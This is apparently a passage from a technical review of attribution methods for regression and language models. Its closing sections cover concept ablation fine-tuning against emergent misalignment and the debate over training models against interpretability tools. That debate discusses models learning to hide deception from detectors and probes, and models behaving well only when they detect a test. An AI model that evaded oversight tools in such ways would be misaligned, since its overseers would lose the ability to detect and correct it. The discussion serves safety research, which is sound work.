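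Sithakoul and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of their attributions and measure the absolute change in the output. They compared this with using signed scores on a dataset of diamonds. When they removed features in order of their signed scores, the test result changed noticeably at the beginning, hardly at all in the middle, and noticeably again at the end, where the large negative scores were. With absolute values, removing the most important features had the greatest effect, and the effect then diminished, as expected.

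Using absolute values also has drawbacks. In the house example, the total change is 20 after the first step but only 10 after the second, because the two effects partly cancel. The test can't detect a wrong sign either. If the area's attribution were +10 instead of −10, the features would be in the same order and the result would be the same. If the attributions are complete, a stricter test can compare each signed change with the change predicted from the sum of the scores removed so far, which here is −20 and then −10. These match exactly only when features act independently, so in other models a discrepancy may reflect interactions instead of a bad attribution.

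The replacement value also affects the attribution. Sithakoul and colleagues replaced features with zero after scaling them, and they call for more research on this choice. Setting the area of the house to zero square metres would lower its predicted price by 200, far more than the difference from any realistic house.

### Angles and rotations

Some regression models predict a quantity that a single number represents poorly. *Attribution Through the Decoder*, by Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), examines networks that predict angles, gaze directions and rotations. These networks output several raw numbers, which a fixed formula, the decoder, converts into the prediction. For example, a network that estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant outputs two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, representing the sine and cosine of an angle on a 24-hour clock. Only the direction of the vector $(z_1, z_2)$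 matters, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) decode to the same time.

Researchers often explain the sum of the two raw numbers, which can fail in two ways. An input that doubles the pair from (1, 1) to (2, 2) gets credit for doubling the sum, even though the predicted time stays the same. An input that turns the pair slightly away from (1, 1) changes the predicted time but gets no credit, because one number rises by as much as the other falls and the sum stays the same.

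The remedy is to differentiate the decoded angle $\theta$ itself:

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{z_1^2 + z_2^2}\left(z_2\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x_i} - z_1\,\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

If an input changes both numbers by the same proportion, the two terms in brackets cancel. Directions and rotations in three dimensions can change in more than one way, so attributing them requires several gradients instead of one.

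Bin Zaqy and Bent tested this on artificial images in which one half determined a direction and the other half only the length of the raw output. For directions in three dimensions, Grad-CAM on the raw numbers placed 72% of its attribution on the irrelevant half, while Grad-CAM through the decoder placed less than 0.1% there. But the two halves passed through separate parts of the network, and the difference between the Grad-CAM versions almost disappeared when a single network processed both.

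Results on photographs were mixed. For networks that estimate an object's rotation, removing the highest-scoring pixels changed the prediction by an average of 63.0 degrees with attribution through the decoder, compared with 48.9 degrees with the sum of the raw numbers. A single target that ignored irrelevant changes in the raw numbers reached only 49.2 degrees, so most of the gain came from following every way the rotation could change. On the plant photographs, the same idea improved Grad-CAM on two networks, worsened it on two others, and made almost no difference to Integrated Gradients.

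Deletion tests on angles also need a distance measure that wraps around. If the predicted time moves from 23:50 to 00:10, subtraction gives a change of 23 hours and 40 minutes, but the actual change is 20 minutes.

### Which differences are mathematical?

Higgs and colleagues write that "the mathematics transfers; the interpretation does not," which fairly describes the reference problem. A classifier's score is a number, and its attributions depend on the reference input, as they do in regression. SHAP normally compares the score with its average, not with the decision boundary. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that one reference without any signal should suffice for classification because the classes already define the question. That holds for "pneumonia or not", but a doctor may also ask why the model favours pneumonia over bronchitis, or why this patient's risk is higher than last week's.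 Those questions need different comparisons, as do questions about prices in regression.

The decoder problem is mathematical, and it also occurs in classification. An input that adds 5 to the score of every class leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but an attribution of one raw score can still credit that input.

Classification and regression differ in whether the scale of the model's output matters. Doubling the distance between a classifier's scores and its decision threshold changes no decisions, but doubling a correct price prediction makes it wrong. The size of an attribution therefore has a fixed meaning in regression, but not in classification when only the decision matters.

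The tasks also differ in whether a higher output is better. In training, a higher probability for the correct class always lowers a classifier's prediction loss, so positive contributions to that class help. In regression, whether a higher prediction is more accurate depends on the true value. For example, relative to the average house, the area contributes −10 to the predicted price of 240. If the house sells for 250, leaving out that contribution would make the prediction exactly right, but if it sells for 235, the error would grow from 5 to 15. The attribution is the same in both cases, so a developer has to compare the prediction with the true price to know which contributions help.

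## Have attributions improved regression models?

Several studies report that using attributions made a regression model more accurate, but most do not rule out simpler explanations for the improvement. Attributions alone do not show which contributions make a prediction more accurate, so researchers have used them to choose a model's input features, or penalised attributions that conflict with outside knowledge, and then checked whether the error fell.

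### Selecting features for a turbocharger model

*Enhancing Feature Selection and Interpretability in AI Regression Tasks Through Feature Attribution* (Hinterleitner, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues, 2024) used Integrated Gradients for feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset to give a model. Attribution is calculated for one example at a time, as *Greedy PIG* (2023) points out, while feature selection is done for a whole dataset. Hinterleitner and colleagues therefore had to combine many attributions into one score per feature.

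There are simpler ways to select features. A filter ranks them by a statistic, such as their correlation with the target, without using the model. A wrapper trains the model on many subsets of features. With 86 features, adding the best remaining one at each step until all are included would mean training the model 3,741 times. Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, selects features as it trains by setting many weights to exactly zero.

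The application was turbochargers for ships and power generation. Their blades vibrate strongly at certain speeds, which can cause fatigue, and testing a design is expensive. The network had to predict the vibration amplitude, expressed as the stress at the most critical points of the blades. The manufacturer MAN Energy Solutions supplied data from test runs, which contained 27,857 measurements after cleaning. Of the 86 features, 67 were thermodynamic, such as temperatures and pressures. The others included rotation speeds, the vibration mode, the measurement time and the labels of the strain gauges (sensors that measure deformation).

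The selection has five steps:

1. A tuning program tries 40 configurations of a network that receives all 86 features, and keeps the best.
2. Integrated Gradients explains this network's prediction for every measurement, using 50 points along each path.
3. The program averages each feature's attributions over all measurements, which gives 86 scores.
4. K-means clustering sorts the scores into $k$ groups, and the program drops the features in the lowest group. It repeats this for every $k$ from 2 to 10.
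5. For each reduced set of features, the program tunes a new network and tests it by five-fold cross-validation. It divides the data into five parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the other four.

K-means chooses the groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$ so that the scores $s_i$ lie as close as possible to the mean $\bar s_c$ of their group:

$$\min_{G_1, \dots, G_k}\ \sum_{c=1}^{k}\,\sum_{i \in G_c} (s_i - \bar s_c)^2$$

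If six features score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 9, then with two groups, the feature scoring 9 gets its own group and the program drops the other five. With three groups, it drops only the first three. In the turbocharger data, using two groups left 27 features, three left 33, four or five left 44, and six to ten left 64.

The choice of $k$ determines the threshold, although Hinterleitner and colleagues present the clustering as a way to avoid arbitrary thresholds. They judged the four resulting sets by their prediction errors. K-means also always produces a lowest group, even if every feature in it is useful.

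### The reference input and the average

The reference input was a vector of zeros, which Hinterleitner and colleagues say represents a machine that doesn't vibrate. But they had standardised the data, so if they applied Integrated Gradients to the standardised inputs, as the network requires, the zeros stood for an average measurement.

This affects the third step. In a linear model, the attribution of feature $i$ would be $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, which averages to zero over the data whatever the weight. Averaging signed attributions could therefore give an important feature a score of zero, a problem that averaging absolute values avoids. Hinterleitner and colleagues describe only a mean, but their feature-importance chart shows absolute values, so they probably removed the signs.

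Hinterleitner and colleagues first tried the scoring on artificial data from a linear formula with 86 features, 28 of which had no effect. The network's mean squared error was 0.00073, and Integrated Gradients ranked the features correctly and gave the 28 useless ones negligible scores. This was an easy test, since ordinary linear regression would also have recovered the formula. They did not report retraining the network without the useless features, so this test does not show whether selection reduces error.

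### Errors before and after selection

The table shows the turbocharger results. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations.

| Selection method | Features | Mean squared error | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 8.72 | 1.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 5.76 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44 | 8.47 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 33 | 9.57 | 1.22 |
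| Integrated Gradients | 27 | 10.16 | 1.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 64 | 7.82 | 1.09 |
| Lasso | 64 | 8.44 | 0.59 |
| Correlation with the target | 64 | 13.03 | 1.99 |
| Lowest scores from Integrated Gradients | 22 | 16.48 | 1.20 |

With the best 64 features, the mean squared error was 34% lower than with all 86. The typical error, in the units of the amplitude, fell 19%, from 2.95 to 2.40. Even the worst fold with 64 features had a lower mean squared error (6.61) than the best fold with 86 (6.81).

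Hinterleitner and colleagues also conclude that selection made the predictions more stable. They measured variation between five folds of the data, not between repeated training runs. One fold, with an error of 11.4, accounts for much of the full network's variation.

The ranking is informative, since the 27 features with the highest scores gave an error of 10.2, while the 22 with the lowest gave 16.5. But the 22 dropped features are still useful. A network that received only those had half the error of a linear regression that received all 86 features (33.0). Correlations between features could explain the low scores. If two sensors measure nearly the same temperature, a network may use both, so each gets only part of the credit. Both could then end up in the lowest group, even though the temperature matters.

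Integrated Gradients also beat the ordinary selection methods, with an error 32% lower than Lasso's. But the comparison favours it because every competing method had to select 64 features, the number that had worked best for Integrated Gradients. Lasso might have done better with 50 or 75. Hinterleitner and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their approach's best result only with standard methods.

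It is also surprising that dropping 22 features helped so much. In a linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $n$ training examples and $p$ features, the expected error on new data is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right).$$

Each fold left about 22,300 measurements for training, so 22 useless features would raise the error of a linear model by only 0.1%. A neural network can overfit more, but probably not enough to account for a 34% difference. Some of the gain may have come from tuning, since two searches of only 40 configurations each can find networks of very different quality. Hinterleitner and colleagues could have checked this by tuning the full network several times, or by dropping 22 random features and tuning again, but they report neither control.

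### Did the selection use the test data?

The measurements used for testing also helped to select the features. Hinterleitner and colleagues computed attributions for the whole dataset and averaged them before running the cross-validation. They then used the same cross-validation to pick the best of the four reduced feature sets, and they describe no separate data for a final test. They could have avoided this overlap by repeating the whole selection within each training portion.

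This mistake probably had a small effect because there were so many measurements. The correlation between a useless feature and the target varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.006 for 27,857 measurements, so a useless feature would rarely look important. The danger is much greater in a study of 200 patients and 12,000 genes, where the standard deviation is 0.07 and the strongest correlation among 12,000 useless, independent genes would typically be nearly 0.3.

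A more serious concern is that measurements from the same test run may resemble one another. Hinterleitner and colleagues do not mention keeping each run within a single fold. The features include the time of measurement and the measurement series and strain gauge labels, so the network might match a measurement to others from the same run in its training data and predict a similar amplitude. The strain gauge label was among the most important features. So was one of five measures of how well the amplitude was evaluated, which an engineer presumably wouldn't have before measuring the amplitude. The reported errors may therefore be much lower than those for a new turbocharger. Holding out entire test series, or all tests of one design, would give a better estimate.

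Other researchers cannot check this, because the data are confidential. The authors' university lists the paper by Hinterleitner and colleagues as not peer reviewed.

### Adding knowledge about genes

The evidence is stronger for Erion and colleagues' penalty, which discourages a network from giving related genes different attributions. Their network used a leukaemia patient's gene activity and the identity of a drug to predict the concentration that would kill half of the patient's tumour cells. The data covered 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs. No patient appeared in both the training and test data, so the network was tested only on new patients.

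Erion and colleagues first tuned an ordinary network, including its weight penalty, using separate validation patients. They then trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between the prediction loss and the attribution penalty. They repeated the experiment ten times and measured $R^2$, the share of variation in drug response that the model explains.

The guided networks had a significantly higher $R^2$ than the ordinary ones (p = 0.002). The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations between repetitions. The gain was small in absolute terms, since the average $R^2$ values Erion and colleagues charted are all between 0.34 and 0.40.

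The gain depended on both the real gene links and Expected Gradients. Neither random links (p = 0.23) nor the same penalty on input gradients produced a significant improvement. The ordinary network already had a tuned weight penalty, so a lack of ordinary regularisation is unlikely to explain the gain.

Attributions may still be only one way to use knowledge of gene links. Adding the same links to Lasso also made its predictions substantially more accurate. Lasso is a linear model, so differences between its weights can be penalised directly. For neural networks, the alternative was graph convolution, which builds the links into the network's structure, but it performed significantly worse than the penalty on attributions (p = 0.004).

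Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (2020), used properties of individual genes instead of links between them. Such properties include how often a gene mutates and whether it regulates other genes. Biologists may suspect that these properties matter without knowing how they determine a gene's importance, so a second network, $g$, learns the relationship:

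$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y} L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\sum_x \big\lVert \phi(x) - g(M)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $M$ contains the properties of every gene, and $g(M)$ is the list of predicted importances. Training alternates between the two networks. $g$ learns from the attributions of $f$ which properties matter, and the predictions of $g$ lead $f$ to give genes with similar properties more similar attributions.

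Weinberger and colleagues tested this on two regression tasks. They predicted the level of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease from 1,742 samples with 12,326 genes each, and how the tumours of 217 leukaemia patients respond to a single drug. The table gives mean squared errors and their standard errors over five divisions of the data.

| Training | Alzheimer's protein | Leukaemia drug |
|---|---|---|
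| No penalty | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| Gene properties as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Attribution penalty, random properties | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Attribution penalty, real properties | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

Guidance with real gene properties reduced the error by 14% on the first task and 16% on the second, compared with no penalty. A simple penalty on absolute weights, which uses no biological knowledge, reduced it by 5% and 11%. Guidance therefore gave errors 9% and 6% lower than this ordinary regularisation, but both differences are smaller than the standard errors. Weinberger and colleagues tested all the methods on five divisions of the data but do not report a division-by-division comparison, which might show a clearer difference.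 The results with random properties do suggest that the content of the knowledge matters.

### Penalising SHAP values

Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, applied one approach to both regression and classification. The model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The training objective had two extra terms that needed no outside knowledge. The first was the entropy of the SHAP values,

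$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total absolute attribution for a prediction. It is zero when one feature has all the credit and largest when all features share it equally. The second term penalised differences between the SHAP values of different examples.

Saadallah intends the second term to make explanations consistent across similar examples, but the formula includes every pair, however different. In a linear model with independent features, two examples' SHAP values for feature $j$ differ by $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$. Averaging the absolute differences over all pairs and summing over features gives

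$$\sum_j |w_j|\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the average distance between two values of feature $j$. This is the Lasso penalty, with each weight multiplied by the spread of its feature. In a linear model, this part of the method would therefore be a form of ordinary regularisation.

Saadallah tested the method on five regression and five classification datasets and reported combined results.

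| Measure | Ordinary LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: root mean squared error | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Regression: $R^2$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Classification: F1 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| Classification: AUC | 0.959 | 0.964 |

The regression error fell by 3%, while $R^2$ stayed the same to two decimal places. The combined error is hard to interpret because the datasets' targets, which include house values, concrete strength and diabetes progression, have different units. If it is a simple average, an improvement of 1.65 on one dataset would account for the whole gain. Saadallah gives no standard deviations or significance tests, so the classification gains could also be due to chance.

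The attributions became more concentrated, as intended, but their stability fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63 in regression and from 0.865 to 0.860 in classification, although the second term was meant to increase it. It's unclear how the penalties influenced the trees, because Saadallah says only that the program updates the model to minimise the total loss. LightGBM normally fits each new tree to the derivatives of the loss with respect to the predictions. Those derivatives alone aren't enough to work out how to change the attributions, because two sets of trees can make the same predictions and have different SHAP values on the training data.

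### How few controlled comparisons there are

The two gene studies replaced the outside knowledge with random information as a control, but the turbocharger and SHAP studies had nothing comparable. The gene studies share two authors, Janizek and Lee, so the case that attributions improve regression rests mainly on biological data from one group of researchers.

Hinterleitner and colleagues note that using attributions to select features has received little attention. They cite a 2023 study in which Van Zyl and colleagues used SHAP and Grad-CAM to select inputs for networks that forecast energy time series, and they call its results on accuracy and training time promising.

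Other work on regression uses attributions only to inspect a model. *Exploration of materials fatigue influence factors using interpretable machine learning* (2024) reports that SHAP values for predictions of fatigue strength agreed with known physical relationships, even though many features were correlated. This is evidence that the model had learned sensible relationships, but not that SHAP made it more accurate. The same applies to the explanations of wind turbines by Letzgus and of estimated ages by Letzgus and colleagues.

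### Where rationales for regression can come from

Rationales are rarer in regression partly because many regression datasets are tables of measurements. An annotator can outline a bird in a photograph but has nothing to outline in a row of temperatures and pressures. Weinberger and colleagues similarly point out that attributions are easy to check when a person can lay them over an image, and much harder to check in many other fields. Hinterleitner and colleagues let the network rank the features, partly because it may find patterns unknown to experts.

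Regression also requires more detailed knowledge. An engineer may know that temperature affects vibration but not whether a particular temperature should add 5 or 50 to the amplitude. That amount also depends on the reference value.

Physical theory can sometimes provide the missing number. For example, in moderate winds, a turbine that converts a constant share of the wind's energy produces power in proportion to the cube of the wind speed $v$. The slope of the power $P$ is then

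$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial v} = \frac{3P}{v}.$$

A turbine producing 800 kilowatts at 8 metres per second should gain about 300 kilowatts for each additional metre per second. A developer could therefore train a network $f$ with the explanation loss

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} - \frac{3f}{v}\right)^2,$$

which gives every measurement its own target without an annotator or a reference input. The stress fields used for crack tips are another example of targets from theory.

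Theory may also supply only part of a rationale. If an engineer knows only that more wind should not reduce the power, the penalty can apply only to negative slopes. The developer must also know where the theory holds. Above a certain wind speed, a turbine limits its output to prevent damage, so the correct slope is close to zero and the cubic rule would push the network towards wrong predictions.

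Developers can also use the same theory without attributions, for instance by calculating power from the cubic rule and training the network to predict only the remaining error. They should measure any gain from an explanation loss against both this simpler method and an unguided model.

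## Can attributions improve language models?

Developers have used attributions to improve language models in two ways. They can add an explanation loss when they train a small model, much as they would with an image classifier. With a large model, they can write the attributions into the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Both methods have raised accuracy in published tests, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from the attributions.

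### Aligning a small model with outside word scores

Voice assistants and banks use small language models to sort requests by intent. Similar intents often share keywords. For example, "set my alarm" and "check my alarm" differ only in the verb. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports that LIME often gives its highest scores to words that several intents share, and that ordinary models make most of their mistakes by confusing these same intents. Training a model to match LIME's scores could make these mistakes more common.

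The proposed remedy, called class-aware attribution priors (CAP), is to compute the scores with a larger language model whose prompt lists all the possible intents. As in LIME, the program deletes random sets of words, here 100 times per request, and fits a linear model to the results. With $p_i$ for the probability that the large model gives to the correct intent after the $i$-th deletion, the word scores $\alpha$ are the solution of

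$$\min_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(z_i - \alpha\cdot m_i\big)^2 + 0.1\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2, \qquad z_i = -\frac{1}{\log p_i}$$

The list $m_i$ has a 1 for each word the program kept and a 0 for each word it deleted. Without "check", the large model should give "set alarm" and "query alarm" about the same probability, so "check" gets a high score. The formula for $z_i$ gives the most weight to words whose deletion lowers a probability that was close to 1. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers $z_i$ from 9.5 to 1.4, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it only from 1.4 to 0.4.

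The hybrid method combines these scores with LIME scores from the same large model and Integrated Gradients from a small model that has already learned the task. A new small model, RoBERTa, then trains to minimize the usual prediction loss plus the squared difference between its own Integrated Gradients and the combined scores.

The table gives accuracies on three collections of requests, with 64, 77 and 150 intents. In the first three columns, RoBERTa had only five training examples per intent. The last column is for requests that another model altered to cause mistakes.

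| Scores in the explanation loss | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 | Banking77, all data | Banking77, all data, altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 70.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 77.0% | 79.1% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 77.9% |
| LIME | 77.1% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 75.9% |
| CAP | 76.6% | 78.8% | 89.2% | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| All three | 79.1% | 78.6% | 89.7% | 93.5% | 85.0% |

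With few examples, the outside scores added little on two of the three collections. On Banking77, Integrated Gradients scores alone did better than the combination, even though they came from a RoBERTa trained on the same 385 examples and so contained no outside knowledge. Much of the benefit may therefore come from constraining the attributions, regardless of which scores are used. The experiments include no control with random word scores, which would have tested this, as random cues did in visual question answering. The results also do not include variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

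The gain on altered requests is much larger, but the test favours the method. The researchers had GPT-4o add keywords from a similar intent to each request, or replace the original keywords with them. They chose the keywords using CAP's own scores, so the test targets the words that CAP had weighted in training. Integrated Gradients alone, without CAP, gained 7.6 points, so some of the improvement is probably genuine.

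For substitutions, it is also unclear which answer is correct. GPT-4o was instructed to write a request with the other intent. If "set" becomes "check", the request's meaning changes, and a model that still answers "set alarm" is mistaken rather than robust.

### Writing attributions into the prompt

Users of large commercial models usually have no access to their gradients. They can still teach such a model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, added attributions from a small model to these examples. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

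1. The developer picks a small proxy model, such as GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters, and usually trains it further on the task.
2. From the held-out questions that the large model gets wrong, the program selects those on which the proxy is most confidently wrong.
3. It computes the proxy's attributions for the correct answer to each selected question and keeps the words with the highest scores, normally five.
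4. It builds a prompt in which each question comes with a sentence naming these words as important clues, followed by the correct answer. The new question goes at the end.

Krishna and colleagues tested AMPLIFY on seven tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, judging what caused an event and finding logical fallacies. With AMPLIFY, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 60.8% when the examples contained only questions and answers, and 62.9% when they also contained reasoning steps written by people (chain-of-thought prompting). For GPT-3, the figures were 67.2%, 56.8% and 58.0%. AMPLIFY did much worse on mathematical word problems, reaching 27.4% compared with 43.5% for chain-of-thought prompting. A list of keywords can identify the relevant numbers but doesn't show how to combine them.

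Some of the tests were small. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the sarcasm test rose from 75.0% to 91.6%, but these percentages are consistent with a set of 36 questions, which would mean it answered six more correctly.

The choice of examples may matter more than the keywords. With randomly chosen examples, AMPLIFY averaged 62.0% on GPT-3.5 and 59.3% on GPT-3, only 1.2 and 2.5 points above prompts without keywords. Krishna and colleagues do not report the natural control, which would keep the selected examples and leave out the keywords.

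The proxy's attributions help even though the proxy is very bad at the tasks, which is also surprising. Before further training, GPT-2 answered 38.8% of the sarcasm questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. With this proxy, GPT-3.5 still reached 88.8%. Attributions perfectly faithful to GPT-2 would describe the evidence behind mostly wrong answers. Perhaps any list of prominent words leads the large model to reread the question, or perhaps most of the improvement comes from the selected examples.

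### Has AMPLIFY been tested on newer models?

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled experiment, on models small enough for researchers to compute attributions directly. It took the keywords from the model that would answer the questions rather than from a proxy. In another version, the model received the correct answer to each example and wrote a short explanation of it. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets and two ways of selecting examples. The different rationales accompanied the same examples, so the choice of examples cannot explain the differences in accuracy.

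| Rationale in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 51% |
| Keywords from a small proxy (AMPLIFY) | 58% | 58% |
| Keywords from the model's own attributions | 61% | 58% |
| Explanations written by the model | 65% | 59% |

Attributions improved accuracy by four to seven points on average, though some individual results got worse. Written explanations did even better, and they don't require an attribution method.

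Bhan and colleagues also tried random keywords with Mistral-7B. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 54.6%, compared with 57.5% to 57.7% for two attribution methods, so the choice of keywords made a difference of about three points. But accuracy averaged 57.6% when Mistral-7B named the most important words itself, so a developer could get the same benefit without computing attributions. None of the methods helped much on Gemma-2B, which has only two billion parameters.

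Krishna and colleagues tested AMPLIFY only on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and there seem to be no published tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The original gains may not carry over to newer models. These often work through a problem in writing before they answer, even when the prompt contains no rationales, and may find the relevant words that way. An up-to-date test would have to compare AMPLIFY with this kind of reasoning, using the same examples in both prompts.

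### Why methods for image masks transfer poorly

Intent classification resembles image classification because the model reads a short input and gives one label. Most uses of language models are different. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of these tokens has its own attribution, with a score for every token in the prompt. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt therefore has 200,000 scores. An explanation loss would need a target for these scores, or some way to combine them.

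Each new token also depends on the tokens the model has already produced. As Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out, attributing every token directly to the prompt ignores this influence. Suppose a prompt describes 3 boxes of 4 pens and says that someone removes 2 pens. The model writes "12" and then "10". If 70% of the attribution for "10" goes to "12" and 30% to the "2" in the prompt, a direct attribution to the prompt finds only the "2". But "12" came from the "3" and the "4". If they share its credit equally, the full attribution is

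$$\phi_3 = 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35, \qquad \phi_4 = 0.35, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.3.$$

Walker and Ewetz follow all such paths through a graph of the prompt and the generated tokens. They report average gains in fidelity of up to 40%. They aim to explain answers. Using the graph in an explanation loss would require recomputing it as the model changes.

The prompt may not contain the evidence for the answer, in which case an annotator has nothing to mark. For example, a model has to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" from what it learned in training. High attribution scores on "capital" and "Australia" would be plausible whether the model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney". Similarly, input attributions do not show whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

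Even when the evidence is in the text, people find it hard to score. The word "check" matters in a request about an alarm because "set alarm" is another possible intent, but it might matter little if the list of intents were different. An annotator would also have to decide how to split credit between "not" and the word it negates. Marking rationales was already slow for the short texts in ER-Test, and a chatbot's prompt can be hundreds of times longer.

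### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Developers can avoid some of these problems by acting on a model's internal features, as in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from 2025. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task, and it can have unwanted side effects. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

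CAFT removes a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept. Class Artifact Compensation does much the same in an image network that has already been trained, but CAFT does it during fine-tuning. The rest of the network receives no signal along $v$, so the gradient of the loss in that direction is zero, and strengthening the concept along $v$ can't lower the loss.

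An explanation loss on input attributions can only train a model to use or ignore particular tokens. Ablating a direction $v$ can target a concept that corresponds to no particular token, and it requires no scores for individual examples. It also adds no penalty that the model could reduce by changing its attributions while still relying on the same features. But the model might still represent the concept along another direction. Developers also have to establish what $v$ represents, which is harder than reading a highlighted word.

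In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) expects the success of such methods to depend on what else the model can learn, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. An intervention must be extremely robust if getting around it is the only way to do the task. If the model can also do the task in an acceptable way, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than switching to that way. Emergent misalignment is an example of this easier case, because a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. Nanda, who worked on CAFT, says cautiously that the approach seems to work somewhat.

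### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to train models on the output of interpretability tools, such as attributions and methods that read internal features. Quintin argued in 2022 that training on input attributions is a useful testbed. Many proposals for making AI safe assume tools that can follow a model's internal computations and guide its training. Such tools could not yet supervise a whole training run, but attribution methods could. A model can exploit the errors in attribution methods, and he expects the same of better tools. Researchers can therefore use attributions now to learn how to measure what an intervention changed and how to organise human oversight.

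The image experiments on optimised attributions support his view that the testbed is informative, because the attributions improved more than the models' behaviour, and other tools may fail in the same way. The experiments are weaker evidence about how a capable language model would respond, because an image classifier that relies on a coloured square has no representation of its developers or of the test.

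The main objection is that training a model against an interpretability tool destroys the tool's value as a test. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two versions of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". A developer who trains only on a model's outputs can use an interpretability tool to check whether the model is misbehaving. If the training also penalises what the tool detects, the model may learn to misbehave in ways the tool misses.

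Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of which are deceptive, and a tool detects 18 of the 20 without any false alarms. Discarding those 18 leaves 82 models, of which two are deceptive, so a model chosen at random is much less likely to deceive. But the tool can't help the developer find the last two, because it passes every remaining model. Training against the tool is riskier than using it to select models, because gradient descent can create new forms of deception that the tool doesn't detect.

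A commenter on Nanda's essay makes the strongest recent version of the objection, arguing that developers need to keep at least one detector out of training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check its internal features. Once they have also trained on the features, they may see no warning signs only because the model has learned to hide them. The commenter also expects AI companies to adopt any technique that seems useful unless someone has already shown that it causes this problem.

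Nanda makes the strongest recent case for research into training on model internals. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures of behaviour but forbid internal ones. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may be easier to specify internally. He also doubts that one intervention would defeat every interpretability tool. If a model learns to evade a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations), developers may be able to train a new probe afterwards. He is more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe during the model's training, because that could teach the model to represent the concept in a way no probe can detect.

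Nanda adds that interpretability has not yet proved reliable as a test, so developers may have less to lose than the objection assumes. The objection was partly about the interpretability company Goodfire, whose *intentional design* describes its plans to shape what models learn. Nanda considers it an open question whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he does not claim that AI companies should adopt them now.

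Byrnes accepts the objection for language models and calls straightforward training of this kind "almost definitely a very bad idea". He makes an exception for systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. Believing that a friend is suffering can feel bad even when the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. In his account, the reward changes what a person wants but does not directly change the beliefs that triggered it, so there is no direct pressure to hide them. Language models lack this separation. Byrnes later added that even a system with it could learn to repeat a deceptive plan that happened to escape detection.

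The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model trained against one tool also becomes unreadable with other tools, and how often the training changes the model's behaviour rather than just hiding it. Experiments could settle both questions. The risk is smaller for a model that sorts banking requests, because its developers can check it on new requests whose correct intents they know. Developers have no comparable check for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test.
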